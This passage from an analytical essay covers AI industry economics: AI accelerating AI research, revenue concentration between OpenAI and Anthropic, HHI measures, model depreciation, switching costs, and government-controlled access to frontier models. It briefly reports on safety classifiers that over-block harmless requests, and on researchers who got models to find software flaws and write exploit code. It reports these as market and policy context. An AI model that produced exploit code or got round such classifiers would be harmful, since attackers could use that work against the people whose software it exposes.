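
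### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can use its newest model for research months before anyone else can rent it. Korinek and Vipra describe an *intelligence feedback loop*, in which the developer with the best internal model uses it to build a better one sooner. Suppose the in-house model doubles the leader's pace of research, while the models its rivals can rent make them 1.5 times as fast. In a year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace, and the rivals make 18 months' worth. The rivals fall behind by another six months' worth each year while the difference in tools lasts. If the leader released each model immediately, this source of divergence would disappear.

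The loop also weakens if research gets harder more quickly than AI speeds it up. A fairly small difference in how hard research becomes is enough to turn an accelerating lead into a fading one. Suppose each doubling of a model's ability makes research 2^r times as fast and the next doubling 2^b times as hard. Each doubling then takes 2^(b−r) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r exceeds b by 0.2, the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. If b exceeds r by 0.2, they take 13.8, 15.8 and 18.2 months.

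Compute for experiments is probably the main bottleneck. In Tadepalli's formula, ten times the research labour on the same chips makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of compute, adding researchers would eventually stop speeding up progress.

In 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold increase over 2021–2025 in the code its engineers ship, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's code figures to estimate a gain of about 2.3 to 2.9 times. It warned that even this could be too high if AI writes wordier code or code that nobody would have bothered to write before. By Tadepalli's formula, a gain of that size in labour would make progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast.

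The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a more direct test of research ability. Nine copies of Claude worked on an open-ended AI safety problem, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The result is striking, but it comes from a single problem on which the agents could measure their own progress. Choosing which problem to work on may be harder to automate.

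The strongest evidence so far comes from METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's internal data, published in November. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. With much less confidence, they attribute perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken literally, these estimates mean that Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and that AI adds another 0.8.

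Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had said only that it might cross it soon. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, though Anthropic redacted parts of the public report.

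The move to reasoning models cannot explain all of the acceleration METR found, although a single jump from a later improvement in training methods could. Epoch AI finds that the best models' progress on its index nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of that speed-up, and the acceleration METR found came on top of it.

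Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, Anthropic may not be pulling ahead of its rivals. METR studied only one company, and the others also use AI for research. If only the leaders had sped up, open-weight models should have lagged further behind in 2026. But Moonshot's lag on release day shrank from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot seems to have sped up too, perhaps partly through distillation. This comparison leaves out the models that developers keep in-house, which matter most to the loop.

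### Capital in place of labour

The last loop is about wealth in general. Today, someone who owns nothing can earn wages, save and invest. If AI and robots replaced nearly all human work, income would go mainly to the owners of assets such as chips, power stations and land, and people without capital would have no obvious way to acquire any. Astral Codex Ten's scenario of permanently frozen wealth depends on people losing this route to capital.

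Wages can narrow a wealth gap even when both people earn the same return on their capital. If one person starts with $100,000, another starts with nothing but saves $5,000 of wages a year, and both reinvest a 5% return, then after 30 years the first has $432,000 and the second $332,000, a ratio of 1.3. If wages disappear after ten years, the ratio stays at 2.6 from then on. If they disappear at the outset, the second person accumulates nothing.

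In this example, replacing labour keeps the gap constant. The gap widens only if the rich also earn higher returns or save a larger share of their income. That is quite plausible if only people who are already wealthy can make the best AI investments. Marciniak cites models in which productivity and inequality rise together when few people own the automation and new human tasks appear too slowly. Even then, taxes, public ownership or gifts could stop the gap from widening.

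The main counterargument is that cheap AI labour makes people more equal. Suing a large company used to require money for a team of lawyers, and much of the advantage of being rich is being able to hire other people. If a $20 subscription did most of that team's work, the large company would lose much of its advantage. This is convincing where labour was what people lacked. But cheap labour doesn't help someone who wants to build a chip factory, because even with free engineers they would still need a site, electricity and billions of dollars' worth of machines. The argument also depends on both sides having AI of similar quality, and a rich litigant may be able to run a stronger model for longer. No country has yet tested either side of the argument, because people still earn most of their living from work.

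### What pulls the other way

The company with the best AI model has changed often. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI had also improved by then, but its best model beat Google's only 55% of the time and that of Anthropic, then in fourth place, 58% of the time. Anthropic had briefly led in March 2024, and Google had led in August 2024. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

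This fits better with a loop that protects a group of leaders, and is hard to reconcile with one in which any small lead compounds quickly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic held the top four places in November 2024, and all four were among the five developers with the most compute a year later. Customers can benefit from competition within such a group even if nobody else can join it.

Researchers carry knowledge between developers when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper has 22 authors, three of whom had moved to OpenAI or xAI by the time it appeared. These moves can also strengthen the leaders, because researchers want to work where the compute is and newcomers have to pay a premium to attract them. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI alongside a $650 million licensing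 deal.

Published methods help smaller developers most when they build models below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective during their sample period. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, partly through methods that individual companies kept to themselves. But leading laboratories have published less since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect ideas to spread anyway, but they expect the market to stay concentrated because newcomers also need compute, private data and the capacity to serve customers.

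In theory, a trailing developer can catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) proves that this will happen if even the developer's least productive kind of investment improves its model by enough. A developer that doesn't meet this condition may still catch up. Whether real developers meet it depends on the same unmeasured returns to compute, data and research that drive the loops.

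Economies of scale and the use of revenue to buy compute are well established, and together they make it very expensive to join the leading group, but they have not kept any one developer in front. User data has been shown to improve some products, but there is little evidence that it keeps large rivals out. There is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that it does so elsewhere. It is still conjecture that this speed-up will let one developer leave the others behind, or that AI will make existing fortunes permanent.

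## Is the AI market winner-take-most?

A *winner-take-most market* is one in which one or a few firms capture most of the revenue and keep it. OpenAI and Anthropic take most of what customers pay specialist AI companies, so the first part of the definition fits reasonably well. It is much more doubtful that the leaders will keep that revenue. The two companies swapped places in early 2026, and on the one large marketplace with public data, a typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue within about three months.

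### Revenue at the top

You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Annualised revenue extrapolates recent sales to a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than the past year's actual sales. In the latest figures available to You and Bye, no other company that mainly develops models had reached $1 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

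The best-known measure of their dominance comes from The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, a May 2026 report on 34 leading AI start-ups with a combined annualised revenue of about $80 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 89% of that revenue, up 4.5 percentage points in six months. Hwang, who summarised the report for the Korean news site DigitalToday, notes that it covers model developers and companies that build applications on models, but leaves out listed companies such as Google and Microsoft. The total therefore omits Google, one of the strongest developers.

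The lead within the pair has changed hands. The first three OpenAI figures below are the combined total minus Anthropic's revenue.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5.5 billion | 15% |
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $21 billion | 30% |
| End of March 2026 | $30 billion | $25 billion | 55% |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | $40 billion | 62% |
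| November 2026 | $81 billion | $70 billion | 54% |

Anthropic's latest figure, for 31 October, comes from a regulatory filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The estimate for OpenAI is from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Epoch AI had extrapolated the companies' earlier growth and expected their revenues to meet in August 2026, at about $43 billion each, but Anthropic was already ahead by the end of March.

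Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI depends partly on accounting. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic reports the full price as revenue, while OpenAI reports only its share. If cloud companies kept 14% of all the revenue Anthropic reports, the two companies' revenues would have been equal in November after subtracting that share. But OpenAI also owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030. If that were subtracted too, Anthropic would still be ahead unless cloud companies kept more than about 31% of its reported revenue.

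### Why the concentration scores disagree

If OpenAI and Anthropic split 89% of a market equally, their shares alone give an HHI of 2 × 44.5², or 3,960. An unequal split gives a higher HHI. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* quotes the report as giving Anthropic "about half" of the $80 billion, and a 50–39 split produces 4,021. The other 32 start-ups add only 4 points if they divide the remaining 11% evenly. Yet Akimitsu's HHI for model use on the OpenRouter marketplace was about 1,150.

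The choice of market explains part of the gap. You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Going by their figures for March and August, the two leaders were then earning roughly $85 billion a year, or 49% of the total. If the two split that share evenly, they add 1,200 to the HHI. If ten equal firms shared the rest, the HHI would be about 1,460, and it would be higher if Google or Microsoft had a larger share.

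The unit of measurement accounts for more of the difference. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses OpenRouter's own records of what each customer used and paid. In April 2026, the HHI among developers was 1,117 by tokens and 3,436 by dollars. Both figures cover the same website, customers and period, so the difference between them comes entirely from prices.

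If developer i sells a share sᵢ of all tokens at an average price pᵢ, its share of revenue is

sᵢpᵢ / (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ).

Suppose one developer sells expensive tokens and eight others sell cheap ones.

| Developer | Share of tokens | Price per million tokens | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expensive one | 20% | $5 | 56% |
| Each of the eight others | 10% | $1 | 5.6% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is 1,200 by tokens and 3,333 by revenue, close to what Borri and colleagues measured. Tokens are better for judging whether users have alternatives, and revenue is better for judging who can afford to train the next model.

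The trend in market concentration also depends on the unit. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the HHI on OpenRouter fell by 26% when measured in tokens but rose by 72% when measured in dollars.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports the steepest decline in market concentration, with the HHI falling from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026 as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. But the paper had no transaction volumes and estimated the shares from proxies, which give DeepSeek 13% of the market. DeepSeek's revenue was below $1 billion when the two leaders were earning about $55 billion, so 13% cannot be its share of revenue. The paper also calls 2,086 "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500, but the market is still highly concentrated under the 1,800 threshold that American authorities now use. OpenAI's early near-monopoly has certainly ended, but the paper does not establish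 that revenue is now widely spread.

Spending by large companies shows a different pattern. The shares below come from *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), and the last column is the sum of the squares of the three shares in each row.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 2,693 |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 2,770 |

Concentration barely changed, but Anthropic replaced OpenAI at the top and Google tripled its share. This is a real example of the pattern in the first section's imaginary four-developer industry. The three companies together now have 88% of the spending, up from 69%.

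### What OpenRouter can and cannot show

OpenRouter's traffic provides evidence against dominance. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) added up the tokens of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
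| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four's token volume nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, while everyone else's grew almost sixteenfold. The four probably still received most of the spending. In April, closed models had 52% of OpenRouter's tokens and 85% of its spending, so customers paid about 5.2 times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones. At that price ratio, 23% of the tokens would account for about 60% of the spending.

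OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handled about 2% of the world's tokens in spring 2026. Its customers are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch and can do so by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) points out that large companies with negotiated contracts are absent. A loss of share on OpenRouter therefore shows what happens when switching is very easy, but it is weak evidence of what a hospital or a bank with a three-year contract would do.

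Even these customers rarely divide one job among several models. Seven in ten OpenRouter accounts have used at least two providers, but only 36% of applications used more than one model in the latest month. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar pattern among business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share using several models rose from about 25% to 50% in two years, but most of those firms still gave one model more than 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. Winning a small part of a customer's work therefore seldom leads to an even split, so a challenger usually has to replace the existing model.

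Past data from OpenRouter have also been a poor basis for forecasts. In December 2025, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) described open-weight models as having settled at roughly 30% of tokens. By the following April, their share was 48%.

### The price gap

Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, a price ratio of about ten. But open-weight models accounted for less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens throughout 2025. Taboga cites average prices for mid-2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of eight. The ratio of ten compares models with the same benchmark scores, while the ratios of eight and 5.2 compare the models customers chose to buy, so the three figures don't show a falling trend.

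The gap persists largely because more sellers compete to offer open-weight models than closed ones. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and by late 2025, customers could buy each of 14 such models from at least ten hosts, which compete on price. A closed model is available only from its developer and a few cloud partners, so nobody else can undercut them with the same product. Openness makes a model cheaper for users, but it also makes it hard for the developer to earn much, since a customer who rents the model from another host may pay the developer nothing.

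The discount is much smaller for the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3 launched in July 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, a 3.3-fold difference. But K3 used an unusually large number of tokens to reach its answers, so the difference in the cost of running the same set of tests was only 2.3-fold, at $2,437 for K3 and $5,631 for Fable 5.

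### How fast a model loses value

A trained model can become obsolete, even though it does not wear out. To measure how quickly this happens, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. They followed 62 frontier versions, each among the most capable tenth of the models on sale at its release. They tracked each version's share of all revenue after its first four weeks, when customers are still installing it.

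The median model version lost half of its share in twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year, it had about 4% of its original share left. Developers kept versions on sale for a median of 16 months, long after most customers had gone. Customers left because better models had arrived. Four flagship models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely each faced 48 to 74 releases of comparable or stronger rivals. Prices had little to do with the decline, since developers rarely change the price of an existing model.

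A model version could lose share without losing much revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year was earning only 8% less than at the start. A version's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not fall in translation. People who need translations have little reason to switch to each new frontier model, so an older model can keep them as customers for a long time.

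To explain the decline, Zhang and colleagues estimate how customers weigh capability k against price p. Other things being equal, a model's share of tokens is proportional to

e^(2.74k) · p^(−0.69),

where k counts standard deviations of capability among the models on sale. A model one standard deviation better than another gets 15.5 times the tokens at the same price. If it also costs ten times as much, it still gets about three times the tokens and therefore about 32 times the revenue. The price effect is probably too small, because expensive models may have other advantages that the data do not capture. But the estimate suggests why a capable model can take most of the money even when cheap ones are plentiful.

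Demand's sensitivity to capability gives the leader a lot of revenue but also makes its lead fragile. In this model of demand, a version that stays the same loses half its share when its rivals' average capability rises by ln 2/2.74, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The market looks close to winner-take-most at any given moment, but the leader has to outdo its rivals again every few months to keep its position.

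Where a model's customers go matters as much as how fast they leave, because a company keeps its position if they switch to its own newer model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025. Four weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the older model had only a quarter of its former share. Demirer and colleagues also find that new Sonnet models took demand mainly from older ones. Over a version's whole decline, however, Zhang and colleagues attribute about four fifths of the loss to newer models from other companies, or two thirds with a different definition of a frontier model. Both findings can be right, because a successor may take customers quickly while rivals take more of them over the following months.

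Developers stay at the top much longer than models do. Of the ten models with the most spending on OpenRouter, 35% were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80% of the top ten developers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries over into its next models loses 39–50% of its value a year, while a single model version loses 96%. A developer that stopped improving would be in serious trouble within two years, but it would have time to recover from one bad release.

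### Why customers stay

*Switching costs* are what a customer has to spend, redo or give up to change supplier. Taboga's examples for a chatbot user are the history of past conversations and the personalisation built on it. A software company that switches has to reconfigure its coding tools, reconnect them to its databases and renew their access permissions. It may also have to rewrite its prompts and repeat the tests that showed the old model was reliable.

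Customers also buy more than the model, including software that manages its work, search tools, technical support, and a contract that makes somebody liable if confidential data leaks. A hospital cannot get that contract by downloading a model. Moonshot struggled to provide even basic service after releasing Kimi K3, and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

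A simple calculation shows when leaving is worthwhile. If a customer pays B a month, a new model would be k times cheaper for the same work, and moving costs C once, the move pays for itself after

C / [B(1 − 1/k)] months.

A customer who spends $10,000 a month and faces a moving cost of $40,000 recovers that cost in five months by switching to a model that is five times cheaper. At the 2.3-fold price difference between Fable 5 and K3, it takes about seven months. A firm that spends only $1,000 a month and has the same moving cost would need more than four years even with the model that is five times cheaper, and that model would be obsolete well before then. Customers with large bills therefore have the most reason to switch. According to Taboga, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

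Companies in general rarely switch model providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of teams did so in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Companies more often add a second provider than drop the first.

This can be consistent with OpenAI's fall from 50% to 27% of enterprise spending, because a company can lose share in a growing market without losing customers. Suppose total spending triples. A company that keeps all its old customers, worth half of the original market, and wins 15% of the new spending ends up with (0.5 + 0.15 × 2)/3, or 27%, of the total. Rapid changes in share therefore do not prove that customers can leave easily, since they may only reflect many customers choosing for the first time.

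### Different answers at different layers

Hosting open-weight models is the most competitive layer. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of hosting companies on OpenRouter rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by December, and a customer can change hosts without changing the model. Newcomers with enough money and chips can also make open-weight models, and by December 2025 OpenRouter had carried models from 75 such developers. No company has lasting dominance in this part of the market, and a user who needs a clinic's letters summarised can choose among many sellers.

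By contrast, the number of companies offering closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, and two companies now earn most of the revenue outside the listed technology giants. This part of the market is best described as a contested oligopoly, in which a few firms are far ahead of everyone else but compete hard with one another. Anthropic's rise from 12% to 40% of enterprise spending in two years shows that a smaller firm in this group can overtake the leader. The supply of chips and chipmaking machines is far more concentrated, and its leaders are much harder to replace.

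The two leaders have high revenue but not yet the profits that usually come with dominance. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that together they were spending over $30 billion a year more than they took in, mostly because of training. A model's share of revenue halves in about three months, so they cannot stop training and keep earning from the models they have. The need to keep training favours companies that can raise enormous sums, which keeps the leading group small, but it also prevents any of them from relying on an early success.

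The contest could become less open when market growth slows. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, notes that Anthropic warned in its filing of a possible sharp slowdown. In a market of constant size, share can move only when existing customers change how they spend. If 11% of spending changed supplier each year, a company with half the market would lose at most 5.5 percentage points a year, even if it won none of the customers who switched. OpenAI lost 23 points of enterprise share in two years while the market was booming. At 5.5 points a year, the same loss would take more than four years.

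Cost pressure could make the AI market less concentrated. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an AI consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month, and the head of one technology company calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". Customers who accepted high prices while their budgets were growing may consider alternatives more seriously once that growth stops.

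## What can developers use that their customers cannot?

A customer who pays for the best model on sale may still have a weaker one than its developer. The developer can use a newer model in-house for months, give chosen partners access first, and write the contract that limits what everyone else may do. Until recently, few people thought this gap was large. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models inside the laboratories were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free, a remark Willison recorded on his blog. She thought this was a good way to introduce a technology, because people could get a feel for it and prepare for stronger versions.

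In 2025 Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further in *Power to the people*, arguing that electricity, computers and GPS had reached governments and large companies before ordinary people, but that ChatGPT had reversed this order. He said that nobody could buy a better chatbot than the one on everybody's phone, and that Bill Gates talked to the same GPT-4o as everyone else. But he expected that money would one day buy a much better model, giving rich children a better AI tutor than poor children.

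A different kind of change came in April 2026, when most people could not buy the strongest model at any price because its developer chose who could have it.

### Models in use before release

Before a company releases a new model, its staff can test it and use it in their own work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen the safeguards against hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Many customers would accept the security reason, but the delay still extends the period in which only Anthropic can use the model. If an in-house model speeds up research, its developer gains on rivals for as long as they cannot rent it.

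The best evidence of what a withheld model can do comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April and did not put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in important software. The count doesn't show how many of those flaws a public model would have found with the same effort, and Anthropic later found that weaker models could match some of its newest model's security work.

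A US government review scheme agreed in August would shorten developers' head start. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to a new model for 30 days before release, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A company that does so can still use the model freely in the months before the restriction begins.

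### Selected partners

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to fix them before attackers had a similar model. The policy writer Anton Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the first list included no company outside the United States. When Anthropic told the government it planned to add more partners, officials intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company still added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

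OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed this approach as "fear-based marketing". Days later, on 7 May, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests, to a small number of vetted teams. Machine Herald (2026) reports that it formed the top level of a three-level system of permissions. OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing is called Daybreak. OpenAI was more likely responding to the same risk in its own model than copying a rival's marketing.

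On 9 June Anthropic put a Mythos-class model on general sale for the first time. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to partners who already had access to Mythos Preview. The two share the same underlying model but differ in their safeguards, which include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous requests. When a classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

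Anthropic set the classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach anything dangerous. This mostly affects honest users. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is an attack and the classifiers wrongly stop 1% of the others. They would then stop about 100 honest requests for every attack. A security engineer at a small bank may therefore pay for Fable 5 and get Opus 4.8 for the most important part of the job, while an engineer at a Glasswing partner gets the whole model.

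### Government control over access

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

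| Model | First access | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners, early April | About 150 more organisations added from 2 June |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted security teams, 7 May | |
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, 9 June | Offline from 12 June, back for everyone on 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, 9 June | Offline from 12 June, approved for some American organisations on 26 June |
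| GPT-5.6 Sol | A small group of partners, 26 June | Wider launch in July |

The government acted after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the directive denied hundreds of millions of people a general-purpose model but left attackers with the ability that had caused the alarm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

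Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models because Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed their use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports two views of the June directive. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing its own product as dangerous. Both views may be partly right. Either way, a business that had moved its work to Fable 5 on Wednesday lost access to the model on Friday through no fault of its own.

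Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request. Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI only told the government who they were. But Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, from the Associated Press, also describes customers approved by the administration. OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

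None of this was compulsory under the general rules. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary scheme and states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Developers can give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom they work with officials to choose. The partners then get access before the public does. News reports often wrongly describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

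The public may therefore wait through two consecutive periods. If the government took its full 30 days and partners then had the model for two months, roughly the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, everyone else would get it three months after the government did. Someone who relies on open-weight models, which in December 2026 were about three months behind the best models on public sale, would be about six months behind the first users. The partner period can be much shorter than two months, as GPT-5.6 Sol's preview lasted about two weeks.

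The order also widens access by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate. This could help the small bank with the blocked requests more than general release would, if somebody there knows how to use the tools.

Companies cannot easily apply for a privilege when its conditions are secret. In August, officials presented the detailed scheme at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but the administration did not plan to publish it (Fortune, 2026). Axios' sources said that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this secrecy favours the large companies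 that have read the rules. The advantage is real, though smaller developers benefit somewhat from being exempt from the review. Companies hoping to become trusted partners have a clearer grievance. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and describes widespread uncertainty about the list.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government doesn't approve releases by private companies, but two sources said it had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That seems a fair description of June, when one company obeyed a legal order and the other complied with a request it disliked. Quartz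 (2026) also notes that the restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the voluntary scheme.

Allied governments have less access too. In September, reports suggested that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models to test (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. The institute would be losing access it recently had, since it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch.

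### Terms of use and competition with customers

The leading developers' contracts forbid customers to use their models to train competing ones. This doesn't affect a clinic that summarises letters, but it matters a great deal to a software company with a large bill, because the obvious way to save money is to train a cheaper model on the expensive one's outputs. The developer, however, is free to study what its customers sell and offer the same thing.

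Developers can also enforce the clause through the model itself. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, First Public Mythos Model*, a web report that gives little detail, says that Fable 5 hands requests that look like distillation to Opus 4.8, as it does with dangerous security questions. This is more open than the Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers, since Anthropic promises to notify users when it blocks a request. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it says it needs to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admits that it has lost goodwill over the policy. A customer who competes with Anthropic may still dislike trusting it with a month of work.

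Anthropic has cut off customers for getting too close to a rival. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, it withdrew most of the direct access to Claude used by Windsurf, which makes a code editor. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic restored access after a different company bought Windsurf that July. In August 2025 it also cut off OpenAI itself, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using its coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was normal in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and benchmarking. Windsurf's case is more worrying for ordinary businesses, because it lost most of its direct access over a the prospect of an acquisition that OpenAI never completed.

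More commonly, the supplier competes with its customers. Cursor was one of Anthropic's largest customers when Anthropic launched its own coding product, Claude Code, in 2025. In finance, The Information described Claude as a looming threat to Rogo and Hebbia, two start-ups that sell AI tools to banks and investors, though revenue at both was still rising.

A developer has a cost advantage when it competes with its customers. Suppose a programmer uses 20 million tokens a month, and the developer produces tokens for $2 per million and sells them to other companies for $5 per million. The programmer's tokens would cost the developer $40 a month and another company $100.

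| Seller of a $60 subscription | Cost of tokens | Monthly result |
|---|---|---|
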